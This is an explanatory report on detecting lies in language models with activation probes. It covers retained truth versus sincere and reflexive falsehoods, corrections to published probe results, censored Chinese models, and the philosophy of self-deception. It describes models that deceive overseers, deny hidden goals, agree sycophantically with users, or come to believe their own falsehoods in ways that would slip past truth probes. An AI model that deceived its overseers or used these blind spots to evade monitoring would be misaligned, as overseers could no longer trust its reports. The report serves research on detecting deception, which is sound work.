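# Lie detection when a deceptive language model does not represent the truth

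## What a lie detector reads and what it assumes

Lie detection for language models is the attempt to determine whether a model believes the statements it produces. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers increasingly rely on these models for reports that are hard to check, such as whether software is safe to release or whether the model has an undisclosed goal. Reading a report is rarely enough to tell whether the model had the facts right. One family of detectors therefore examines the model's internal states for a mismatch between what the model asserts and what it represents as true.

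Such a detector will miss a falsehood if what the model says doesn't conflict with what it represents as true. The model might have come to represent the falsehood as true, or it might produce the false sentence without evaluating it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some argue that a model must keep track of the truth to deceive well, others that a deceiver can end up believing its own falsehood, and others that a model may have no settled belief for a lie to contradict.

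### Lies, errors and beliefs

In this report, a lie is a statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, build their detectors around this definition because it does not require intent, which is harder to establish. The definition also excludes misleading statements that the model believes to be true. They accept the odd consequence that a lie can be accurate. For example, a model that believes a bridge is closed but reports it open has lied, even if the bridge reopened an hour ago.

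*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) distinguishes models that output falsehoods because they do not know better from models that apparently know a statement is false and generate it anyway. A model may well give a wrong answer about an event that took place after its training data ended, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a detector should not be expected to fire on that answer. Errors caused by ignorance call for fact-checking and play no further part in the argument.

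"Belief" is shorthand for what a model represents as true and uses to reason and act. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use the word in a similar operational sense, without claiming that models literally hold beliefs. Some researchers doubt that even the shorthand refers to anything stable. Beliefs in this sense are also specific to a context, which is the text the model has processed before it responds. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in the same context where it makes the statement. They note that some earlier work accepted a contrary belief from any context.

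The stricter rule suits the study of detectors because a detector has only the internal states from that one context. If those states represent the true answer while the model asserts something false, the model has *retained truth*. If the model believes the false statement in that context, the statement is a *sincere falsehood*.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines lying more loosely, relative to the beliefs of the model's default assistant character. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round, regardless of what it represents as true while in the role. They chose this definition because the user receives the same false content either way. Some of the statements they count as lies could therefore be sincere falsehoods under the stricter rule.

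### From activations to a score

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's activations, and they carry what the model has worked out about the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that takes one such list, h, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give the standard linear form:

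score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Adding b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid function σ maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 3 about 0.95, and a total of −3 about 0.05. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far h lies along it.

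To train a probe, researchers run the model on labeled examples, save the activations from a chosen layer and token, and adjust w and b, but not the model itself, until the scores match the labels. Sturgeon and colleagues, for example, used 800 true and 800 false statements. Researchers also need to choose a threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of ordinary responses trigger one.

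What the probe measures depends on its labels. A *truth probe* learns from statements labeled true or false. Marks and Tegmark used simple ones, such as sentences that place a city in a country. They read the activations at the end of each sentence, where their experiments suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement. In the larger models, true and false statements separated cleanly along a direction, and Marks and Tegmark could make a model treat a false statement as true by intervening on its activations. Used as a lie detector, a truth probe flags a sentence the model asserts if it gets a low truth score.

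A *deception probe* instead learns from honest and deceptive responses. In one method that von Klinski and colleagues replicated, the model processes the same true scientific statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be untruthful. Only the instruction differs and none of the training statements are false, so the probe learns the effect of the instruction.

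The third design, the *follow-up probe*, reads activations later in the conversation. Cooney and colleagues instructed a model either to answer honestly or to lie about which country a famous city is in. They then asked "did you lie?" and trained the probe on the activations at the yes-or-no answer, in the hope that the question would make the lie easier to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues supply both answers themselves, "Yes." and "No.", and subtract one score from the other, which cancels out whatever the rest of the conversation contributes to both.

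### What has to be true for a probe to work

A truth probe catches a lie only if three conditions hold. The model must represent the truth in the context where it makes the false statement. The probe must be able to read that representation. The probe's score must also depend on the truth of the statement being judged, not on something that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

The Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026) argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that a model likely needs "a consistent, strong internal representation of the truth" to deceive only when it will not be caught, or to invent plausible excuses for suspicious conduct. The argument covers only sophisticated deception. The team concedes that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex to a question such as "Are you misaligned?". Smith and colleagues describe the opposite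 extreme, a thought experiment in which the model is only an enormous lookup table of stored responses. An observer might classify some of the responses as deceptive, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the rest.

A probe may fail to read the truth even where a model represents it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model should report a secret bit correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. After training with rewards, a version of the open model Gemma-2-9B answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks two cases of opposite kinds in the right order (a lie above an honest statement, say), where 0.5 is guessing. A truth probe fitted only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival ones, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe fitted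 on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

This is because the true bit and the prescribed answer always match with an ally, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the probe measures. However, the successful probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may have picked up a leftover copy of the input. Still, the experiment shows that a failed readout does not prove the model no longer represents the truth.

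The remaining condition, that the score should track truth, often fails. Von Klinski and colleagues gave models a sum such as 7 + 6 with an instruction to answer in square brackets, then scored two answers: "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the earlier probes favoured the wrong answer, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The one exception was a probe whose scores von Klinski and colleagues consider inverted in general. Many of these detectors had apparently learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true.

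Wording can mislead a probe in a similar way. In one set of test lies, a model denies knowing a hazardous procedure that it does know. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) found that on these lies, a direction built from contrasting personas, the characters a model can adopt, responded more to the phrasing of the reply than to whether the model knew the answer. Moustafa and colleagues tested an ordinary linear probe on the same kind of denial and obtained an AUROC of about 0.14. The lies were so similar to honest answers in what the probe measured that it usually ranked them as more honest than the honest answers.

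### Three working tests of belief

Researchers can use better training data to check the readout and the meaning of the score. Checking that the model represents the truth is harder, because they must judge what the model believes without relying on the detector they are testing. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three kinds of evidence for this judgment.

The simplest evidence of what a model believes is in its context. If a tool has just returned a failed test result and the model reports a pass, they take the model to believe that the test failed. They call such statements contextual falsehoods, since the transcript alone is enough to identify them. All other knowing falsehoods are introspective, meaning the same words could be a lie from one model and honest from another.

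Another test is to make the smallest change to the context that removes the incentive to lie, and see whether the model then asserts the opposite with high probability. In one evaluation, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept an exam question only if a model chose the same answer in all ten neutral runs, and then added a hint that pushed it towards a different answer.

Finally, a model may count as believing a fact if it predicts a body of training text well and could not do so without having absorbed that fact.

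These are sensible rules for labelling data, but only the first uses evidence from the context in which the model makes the false statement. The answer without pressure comes from a slightly different context, and the training evidence isn't tied to any particular context. Both of these rules therefore assume that the model still holds the same belief when it makes the false statement. Smith and colleagues think this assumption can be wrong, because a prompt meant to induce a lie sometimes changes the belief instead. Evidence from the context isn't conclusive either. When they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario about a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President, it replied with stage directions for its own posture and facial expression, as though it took the facts in the prompt for the premise of a story.

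### How retained truth can be missing

Training can overwrite a belief. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers generate articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then train the model further on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 such documents per claim, one claim being that cakes bake at 450°F. The paper measures *belief depth* by testing whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives challenge, and whether the model's activations for it resemble those for genuine knowledge. If an implanted claim passes all three tests, a truth probe has no basis for classifying it as false.

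Context can change a model's beliefs without any training. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to change that identity afterwards. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they interpret the original result as a real change of belief rather than obedience. A persona might also change a model's beliefs about the world, although Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it asserted far more than what it represented as true.

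A false belief can also come from self-deception, which means acquiring or keeping the belief because of a motive rather than the evidence. In a language model, the obvious route would be motivated reasoning in the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. An incentive fixes the conclusion, and the written steps then supply grounds for it. By the time the model states the conclusion, it may represent it as true. But the truth could have been present a few hundred tokens earlier, so the detector's result might depend on where in the context researchers take their reading.

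Lastly, a *reflexive falsehood* is a learned response to a cue that involves no belief about whether the response is true. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Such a model may represent its answers as wrong, may have learned that the right answer is different for Alice, or may simply map the cue to an output. The correct answer could still be stored in the model's weights and appear in the next conversation. But a probe reads activations, and a model that has a shortcut to the wrong answer does not need to compute the right one.

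### An invented safety report

In an invented example, four models each review a design and write the same sentence in a safety report: "This valve is safe at 40 bar." The true limit is 25 bar. A truth probe scores how each model represents the sentence, from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and raises an alarm if the score is below 0.2.

| Model | Origin of the sentence | Truth score | Alarm | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
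| A | Represents the limit as 25 bar, but its instructions favour approval | 0.05 | Yes | Lie |
| B | Further training on documents that give 40 bar | 0.94 | No | Sincere falsehood |
| C | Started from 25 bar and argued itself up to 40 to avoid a costly delay | 0.86 | No | Sincere falsehood |
| D | Learned to emit this sentence whenever a valve form appears | 0.52 | No | Reflexive falsehood |

A model whose system prompt had convinced it that the limit was 40 bar would look like B. All four reports are equally dangerous to the people standing next to the valve, but the probe still works as it should. On B and C it correctly reads a mistaken model, and on D it has nothing to read. Raising the alarm threshold to 0.6 would catch D, but the probe would then also flag every honest statement that a model was unsure about.

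### The ceiling on detection

The example generalises into a limit on what such a detector can achieve. Take a set of deceptive statements, counting every false statement that misleads people as a lie would, whatever the model believes. Let k be the share of them with retained truth. Let r be the detector's detection rate on that share, and f the rate at which it flags the rest. Recall, the proportion of all deceptive statements that the detector flags, is then the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each group is:

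recall = k·r + (1 − k)·f

Suppose k = 0.6, r = 0.95 and f = 0.01. Of 1,000 deceptive statements, the model retains the truth for 600, and the detector flags 570 of those. It flags 4 of the other 400, so recall is 0.574. A perfect readout (r = 1) would raise recall only to 0.604. The maximum recall is k + (1 − k)·f, which is close to k whenever f is small.

And f will usually be small, because a truth probe should respond to a sincere falsehood as it does to any honest statement. It should therefore flag sincere falsehoods at about its false-alarm rate, which operators deliberately keep low. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured something close to this in a model they had trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. With false alarms at 2%, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free-tier users.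 They suggest that the model's persona may not believe it has the goal when it is talking to free-tier users.

The value of r may also be too high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe caught 96% of role-played lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, corrected a discrepancy in how the code set the threshold, and got 73.2%. With r at 0.732 and k still at 0.6, recall drops to 0.44.

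Measured recall does not determine k. A recall of 0.574 could mean that the model did not represent the truth for 40% of its deceptive statements and the probe caught nearly all the others. It could also mean that the model represented the truth for every deceptive statement and the probe caught 57.4% of them. A better probe would help a lot in the second case and hardly at all in the first. The views about deceptive models differ mainly over which case is closer to the facts.

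## The view that models keep the truth while saying something false

The most hopeful view for people who build detectors is that k is close to 1, meaning that a deceptive model nearly always retains the truth and a probe that misses a lie has failed to read the truth the model retained. Cooney and colleagues consider the intuitive case strong, since a model likely encodes something about whether its current output is honest. Proponents can argue from how models learn, how they compute false answers, and what a deceiver has to know to avoid getting caught.

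### Predicting text rewards tracking the truth

A language model learns by predicting the next token of human text, some of which is false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why distinguishing true statements from false ones would help the model predict. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model should assign a higher probability to the next claim being that the Earth is flat. In a set of news articles whose events annotators had labeled, 2.09% of the events with a definite label were false. If falsehoods were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

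They then built a toy version of this world. Each training example pairs a subject with an attribute, twice: the capital of France with Paris, say, then Churchill's nationality with British. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of example it is reading will predict the second attribute better. If there are very many possible attributes, the saving is

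H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. That is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and only about 0.08 at ρ = 0.99. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, first memorized the facts and then, more slowly, learned to separate true from false along a line. In the simplest network, the model retrieves the attribute it has stored for the subject and subtracts the one in the text. The two cancel if they match and leave a residue if they don't. This model has to retrieve the true answer in order to register that a statement is false.

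In this argument, "true" means whatever claim about a subject is most common in the training data. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a model to track agreement with most of its training text. If most of the text on a subject repeats the same falsehood, the model would learn to treat that falsehood as true.

### How a model computes a false answer

A model could in principle produce a false answer without computing the true one. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia, and switched off parts of the network to see which ones the lie depended on. The model formed the lie at a few formatting tokens between the user's question and its reply. Information about the subject of the question reached these tokens at around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reached them at layers 11 and 12.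 The result reached the final token before the answer at around layer 13. The model did not use these tokens in the same way when it told the truth.

Lying also depended on very few components. The model has 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens. On questions the model normally got right, switching off 12 heads reduced lying to the model's ordinary error rate. When told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, the model first described him as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads switched off it described him as the founder of Amazon.

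So lying is an extra step here, and without that step the model gives the true answer. This doesn't prove that the true answer was present during the lie, because without the step the model may look up the answer as it would for any honest question. In the Australia example, the intermediate layers showed candidate lies, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", before the model settled on one.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) looks for a signal of the error in sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistake. In twelve open models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how strongly they responded to a user's false belief, and again by how strongly they responded to a false statement on its own. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%,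 while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The shared heads apparently carry a signal of the error that helps the model resist agreeing with the user, and the model keeps the underlying knowledge without them.

Further training can also change the behaviour without removing the signal. Llama 3.3 70B has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 70B and gave in to users about a tenth as often, but largely the same heads responded to both kinds of error.

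Pandey concludes that these models register the error and agree anyway. The silencing experiment supports this less directly than it seems to, because it mostly changed the outcome on prompts where the model had resisted agreeing. On the 28% of prompts where the model agreed from the start, the error signal could have been weak or absent. Pandey also cites more direct evidence from earlier work by Halawi and colleagues, who gave models examples with wrong labels and found that intermediate layers computed the right label before later heads copied the wrong one.

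### What a competent deceiver has to know

The remaining argument concerns the deception that people worry about most. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many and may respond to anything that correlates with lying. Under the strong hope, it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. They give a reason to pursue the strong hope, which other proponents can extend into a full argument for retained truth:

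1. The most dangerous deception serves a goal that a model pursues in many contexts and conceals in all of them.
2. To carry out such a plan without getting caught, the model must choose its actions by their real consequences, such as which log file an auditor will open.
3. An agent that chooses well over many steps must have an accurate model of its environment.
4. That model includes the facts it lies about. A model that didn't know a test had failed would have no reason to hide the result.
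5. It needs those facts while it is lying, because the lie has to fit everything the listener can check.
6. The truth is therefore present in the activations during the lie, where a good enough detector could find it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of the third step. Their agent receives goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence. It achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state of the world to another. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

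|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The observer repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and records which one it pursues, since a competent agent tends to pick the one it is more likely to achieve. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate could be off by 0.75 for n = 2, which makes it useless, but the maximum error is about 0.07 for n = 101. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) reaches the same accuracy at n = 901, so an agent that can follow long plans at all must have learned a lot about how its world works.

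The proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, which a deceiver generally can't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. The estimates recovered from partly random agents are worse.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the agent's choices to its activations. The theorem concerns how an agent would act across many possible goals, and it leaves open where in the network the information is stored and whether it is active while the agent writes a particular sentence. Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that care only about the immediate outcome, whose choices give no useful information about P. A model that only needs its next reply to pass inspection may be closer to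 that case.

Cooney and colleagues themselves think a model could probably have a misaligned goal that it wasn't aware enough of to report, even if it were honest. Those who take self-deception seriously also reply that a deceiver may be more convincing if it believes its own story. The argument is therefore much stronger for long-running schemes than for single false replies, which make up most of the available test data.

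### The first probe results and a correction

If models still represent the truth when they say something false, a probe should be able to detect lies unlike those in its training data. The deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 was an early success at this, even after a correction lowered its detection rate on role-played lies from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the original figure only by following the released code where it differed from the published method. The method scores each response by averaging its token scores, then sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it. The code instead pools the token scores from all ordinary responses and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile. Long responses contribute more tokens to the pool, so the share of ordinary responses that exceed the threshold need not be 1%.

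The correction moves the threshold but not the scores, so the probe ranks responses exactly as it did before. Its detection rate of 73.2% is also far above the 1% expected from an uninformative detector. However, it is unclear why the probe missed the other 26.8%. It may have missed some lies that the model still represented as false, or the role may have changed what the model represented as true.

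Cooney and colleagues also tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. They take this as some evidence that representations of honesty become more accessible as models improve. The trend also held for the two detectors that don't rely on activations, one of which reads the chain of thought while the other uses output probabilities. They still consider the strong hope well out of reach, because most of the detectors did far worse on models trained to hide a goal.

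### A larger training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected that earlier probes had been trained on too little data with too little variety. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added. In one set, each transcript starts with a conversation in which the assistant answers honestly or deceptively, adds a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and ends with "Yes" or "No". The label depends only on whether this last reply is true. "No" is false after an honest answer and true after a deceptive one, so a probe can't succeed by associating one word with lying.

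Most of the rest comes from deception games, instructions or pressure to lie, and long conversations in which the assistant has already behaved badly. An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, and other models wrote nearly all of the text that the probed models read.

Many of their tests use the contrast between the scores for "Yes." and "No." after a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?". The contrast should be high after a lie, because "Yes." is then false and "No." is true. If a probe adds 0.3 to its score for anything political, both scores rise equally and the contrast stays the same, but a bias that affects only one of the replies still changes it.

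All the training lies are contextual or contradict common knowledge, whereas the two tests that matter here use introspective ones.

### Answers that change after a hint

In the first test, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave models the exam with and without hints. The hint was an answer key that pointed to a different answer from the one the model had given in all ten neutral runs. They sampled each prompt up to 16 times to get one reply that followed the hint and one that kept the original answer. This left 197 to 601 questions per model. They removed replies that mentioned the answer key and, in the main test, hid the model's reasoning from the probe. The follow-up question was "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?"

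The study's most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads six layers across the whole final exchange. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, its AUROC was close to 1. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest statements, it caught between 53% and 97% of the hint-driven answers from these and three other large models, and flagged at most 7% of the honest ones. Two simpler probes, which read only the last token, never caught more than 42%. Because all the probes were tested on the same models and answers, many of the simpler probes' misses were failures to read information that the models' activations contained, as people who think models keep the truth would predict.

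But the follow-up question is about the reason for the answer, not the answer itself. A model might reasonably treat an answer key as evidence and come to believe the new answer, while still representing that it would have answered differently without the key. Claiming that the key made no difference would then be a lie, and flagging it would be correct. The test therefore gives good evidence that models keep track of why they answered as they did, but weaker evidence that they still represent their original answer as true.

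Much of this information was also available in the models' output. For the same Qwen models, comparing the probabilities each model assigned to an admission and a denial worked about as well as the best probe.

### What censored models still know

Political censorship provides a test case that researchers did not have to construct. Models developed in China often give false answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked whether these models still know the facts. They wrote 90 questions and used an uncensored OpenAI model as the source for more than 1,500 facts that complete answers could mention. For a question about symbols of the Tiananmen protests, these facts include candles and the image of Tank Man.

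One Qwen model with 8 billion parameters revealed 26% of the facts across ten answers per question. After further training on general examples of honesty, it revealed 73%. None of those examples were about the censored topics, so the extra facts had to come from the model itself. Other methods worked without any training, such as placing 16 unrelated questions and truthful answers before the sensitive question, or having the model continue a plain text in which an "Unbiased AI" speaks next. Both of these methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

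All of these methods change the context, so they show that the weights store the facts, but they don't show that the model represents those facts while denying them. Even random chat examples made the answers more honest, which we would also expect if the censorship were a reflex tied to a particular cue.

The same models were good at judging their false answers afterwards. When Casademunt and colleagues presented an answer as another model's, the censored model classified it almost as well as the uncensored one did. Asking the models to confess was less reliable, and the 8-billion-parameter model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

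Casademunt and colleagues also trained deception probes on true statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. These probes could classify the censored answers too, which they take as further evidence that the models represent whether those answers are true. The training data was unrelated to China, but they chose the wording of the instruction partly by how well the probe did on a separate set of censored questions.

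Hollinsworth and colleagues reused the 90 questions on five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model. An AI judge rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, and they kept only answers rated above 90 out of 100 (deceptive) or below 10 (honest). Without any political retraining, all four of their probe designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters. On that model, they scored between 0.61 and 0.80. Keeping only these extremes makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because it excludes between 81% and 92% of each model's answers.

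### Truth or official register

A censored answer is false and also tends to sound like a government statement, so a probe might respond to that official style whether or not the model represents the truth.

Such signals are easy to find. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes to distinguish politically sensitive prompts from similar harmless ones. Accuracy on the training prompts was 100% in all nine models, but this is weak evidence because 48 examples are easy to separate in a space of thousands of dimensions. Probes could also perfectly separate food from technology, and even prompts with randomly shuffled labels. A more informative test used a topic that the probes had not seen. Accuracy on that topic was between 93.8% and 100% in eight models, while shuffled labels gave about 50% in a similar test.

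*How Alignment Routes* (2026) compares what four of these models wrote in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, whereas GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%. Yet probes could read political sensitivity about equally well in both. These probes don't measure whether an answer is true, but their results show how strong a signal unrelated to truth can be.

A suitable control would vary truth and register independently on the same topic. With four invented sentences, the two explanations predict:

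| Sentence | Truth and register | Register detector | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Under the firm leadership of the Party, the events of June 1989 ended without a single death." | False, official | Flags | Flags |
| "Under the firm leadership of the Party, the army cleared Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989." | True, official | Flags | Passes |
| "Soldiers killed nobody in Beijing in June 1989." | False, plain | Passes | Flags |
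| "Soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989." | True, plain | Passes | Passes |

A political test naturally collects official falsehoods and plain truths, and both detectors give the same result on these. Only official truths and plain falsehoods can distinguish the two detectors. A stricter control would use identical text to compare a model that has learned the facts with a version that has not. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar pair of models to study hidden goals, and the same denial was a lie from one model and honest from the other.

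Some of their political results already count against the register explanation. The contrast score cancels any effect of tone that is the same for "Yes." and "No.", and the probes transferred to political answers without being trained on them. The probes also performed weakly on the smallest model, which fits the register explanation poorly because Frank could read political sensitivity almost perfectly from models with about 4 billion parameters. However, the honest answers came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so a probe could gain something just by recognising the question. Retained truth is the more likely explanation, but the control is still needed to test it.

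### Misleading with true statements

A model can retain the truth and still deceive without lying, so a lie detector would find nothing. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) borrows an example from an American court case. An examiner asked a Mr. Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and he answered that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

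Berger asked three small open models 97 multiple-choice questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer, and a misleading but true answer. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it 22 times, which is no better than chance.

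Truth probes trained on isolated statements flagged 79% to 84% of the lies but only 47% to 57% of the misleading truths. They also flagged 18% to 28% of the honest answers. When Berger trained and tested the probes on short dialogues instead, they flagged 64% to 83% of the misleading truths and at most 19% of the honest answers. Berger suggests that a question makes it easier to recognise a statement as deceptive. But the misleading statements are true, so a probe that flags them must be responding to something other than falsity, perhaps to the reply not answering the question.

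## The view that a deceiver can come to believe its own falsehood

People sometimes deceive themselves before they deceive others. For example, a founder who stops reading bug reports may come to believe her own claim to investors that the product is almost ready. If language models can do something similar, then k, the share of deceptive statements for which a model retains the truth, may be well below 1. This share may also fall as detectors improve, if believing a false claim becomes less likely to be detected than lying about it.

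Philosophers, biologists and psychologists developed this argument about people before anyone applied it to models. They disagree about what a self-deceiver still knows and whether self-deception helps people deceive others.

### What a self-deceiver still knows

If self-deception worked like ordinary deception, one person would be both deceiver and victim, and would have to believe a claim while knowing it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a further puzzle about how anyone could deceive themselves, since a trick shouldn't work on the person playing it.

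The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that the self-deceiver has both beliefs, but held that a boundary separates them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains, he distinguished believing two contradictory things from believing a contradiction. Someone can believe that p and also believe that not-p, without believing "p and not-p", if the two beliefs stay apart. On this account, the true belief also motivates the self-deception. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Nazi official recognises that his actions implicate him in serious evil, which gives him his reason to deceive himself.

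Mele (1998) argues in *Real Self-Deception* that ordinary cases of self-deception need no boundary because they usually involve only one belief. In his example, Sam has good reason to trust his wife Sally until she starts coming home late and a friend reports seeing her at the theatre with a Mr. Jones. Sam doesn't want her to be having an affair. He reasons that a woman having an affair would hide it, so the public outings must be innocent. He asks Sally for an explanation and accepts it, and he looks harder for reassuring evidence than for evidence of an affair. He ends up falsely believing that she is faithful, without ever having believed that she was unfaithful.

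Mele gives four conditions that together are enough for self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. A motive biases how the person treats the relevant evidence.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief better.

None of these conditions requires the person to believe the truth at any time. Mele supports the account with an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine puts women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, the difference was much smaller and ran the other way. When the article described a milder danger, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were as convinced as the other women. The heavy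 consumers who read about the serious danger may have looked harder for flaws, or read less carefully, but nothing suggests that they first believed the article and then suppressed that belief.

Suppose Sam tells his sister that the marriage is fine. If Davidson is right about him, a perfect reading of his mind would find the belief that Sally is having an affair, and a lie detector that looks for a belief contradicting his statement should flag him. If Mele is right, the reading would find the belief that she is faithful, along with memories of the late nights and the theatre. An investigator could work out the truth from those memories, but Sam hasn't, so the same detector should pass him.

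Some cases fall between these two. Critics of Mele point to people whose behaviour seems to show that they know the truth, such as a student who says she is doing well in biology but avoids her test results and rushes away from her teacher. Mele replies that she need only suspect the truth, and he later added such a suspicion to his conditions. A suspicion might lower a truth probe's score for "I am doing well" from, for example, 0.95 to 0.7, which would still be far too high to trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold.

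A deceiver can also know the truth at first and later forget it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an official who destroys the records of her illegal conduct and forges diary entries, knowing she will probably forget doing so. A year later, she reads the diary and sincerely denies everything at an inquiry. A lie detector would have caught her on the day of the forgery but not at the inquiry.

### Bodily signs of a truth that people deny

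Finding the hidden belief would support Davidson's picture, and Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, thought they had found it. They counted a case as self-deception only if a person held two contradictory beliefs at the same time, was unaware of one of them, and had a motive for staying unaware. They played recorded voices to 60 undergraduates and asked whose each one was. People sometimes failed to recognise their own voice while their skin conductance, a measure of slight sweating, responded as it usually does when people recognise a voice. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people had identified the voice correctly at some level while sincerely denying it.

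In a second experiment, another 60 undergraduates first experienced either success or failure. Those who had failed were more likely to miss their own voice, and those who had succeeded were more likely to mistake other people's voices for their own. Gur and Sackeim had predicted this pattern and took it as evidence that the errors were motivated.

Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, replied that almost exactly the same mismatch occurs when the voice isn't the listener's own. People seem to have no need to hide an acquaintance's voice from themselves. Gibbins and Douglas also offered other explanations for the evidence about motives. Mele goes further and doubts that the skin response indicates a belief. The body may react to a familiar voice at a lower threshold than the one for forming a belief about it.

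The same objection applies to probes. When skin conductance, an internal reading, disagreed with what the speaker said, the researchers treated the reading as the speaker's real opinion. It would be easy to make the same inference when a probe gives a low truth score to a model's sincere-looking answer. But the score could come either from a belief that the answer is false or from a trace of the evidence that plays no part in what the model concludes or does. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test whether the model uses the signal.

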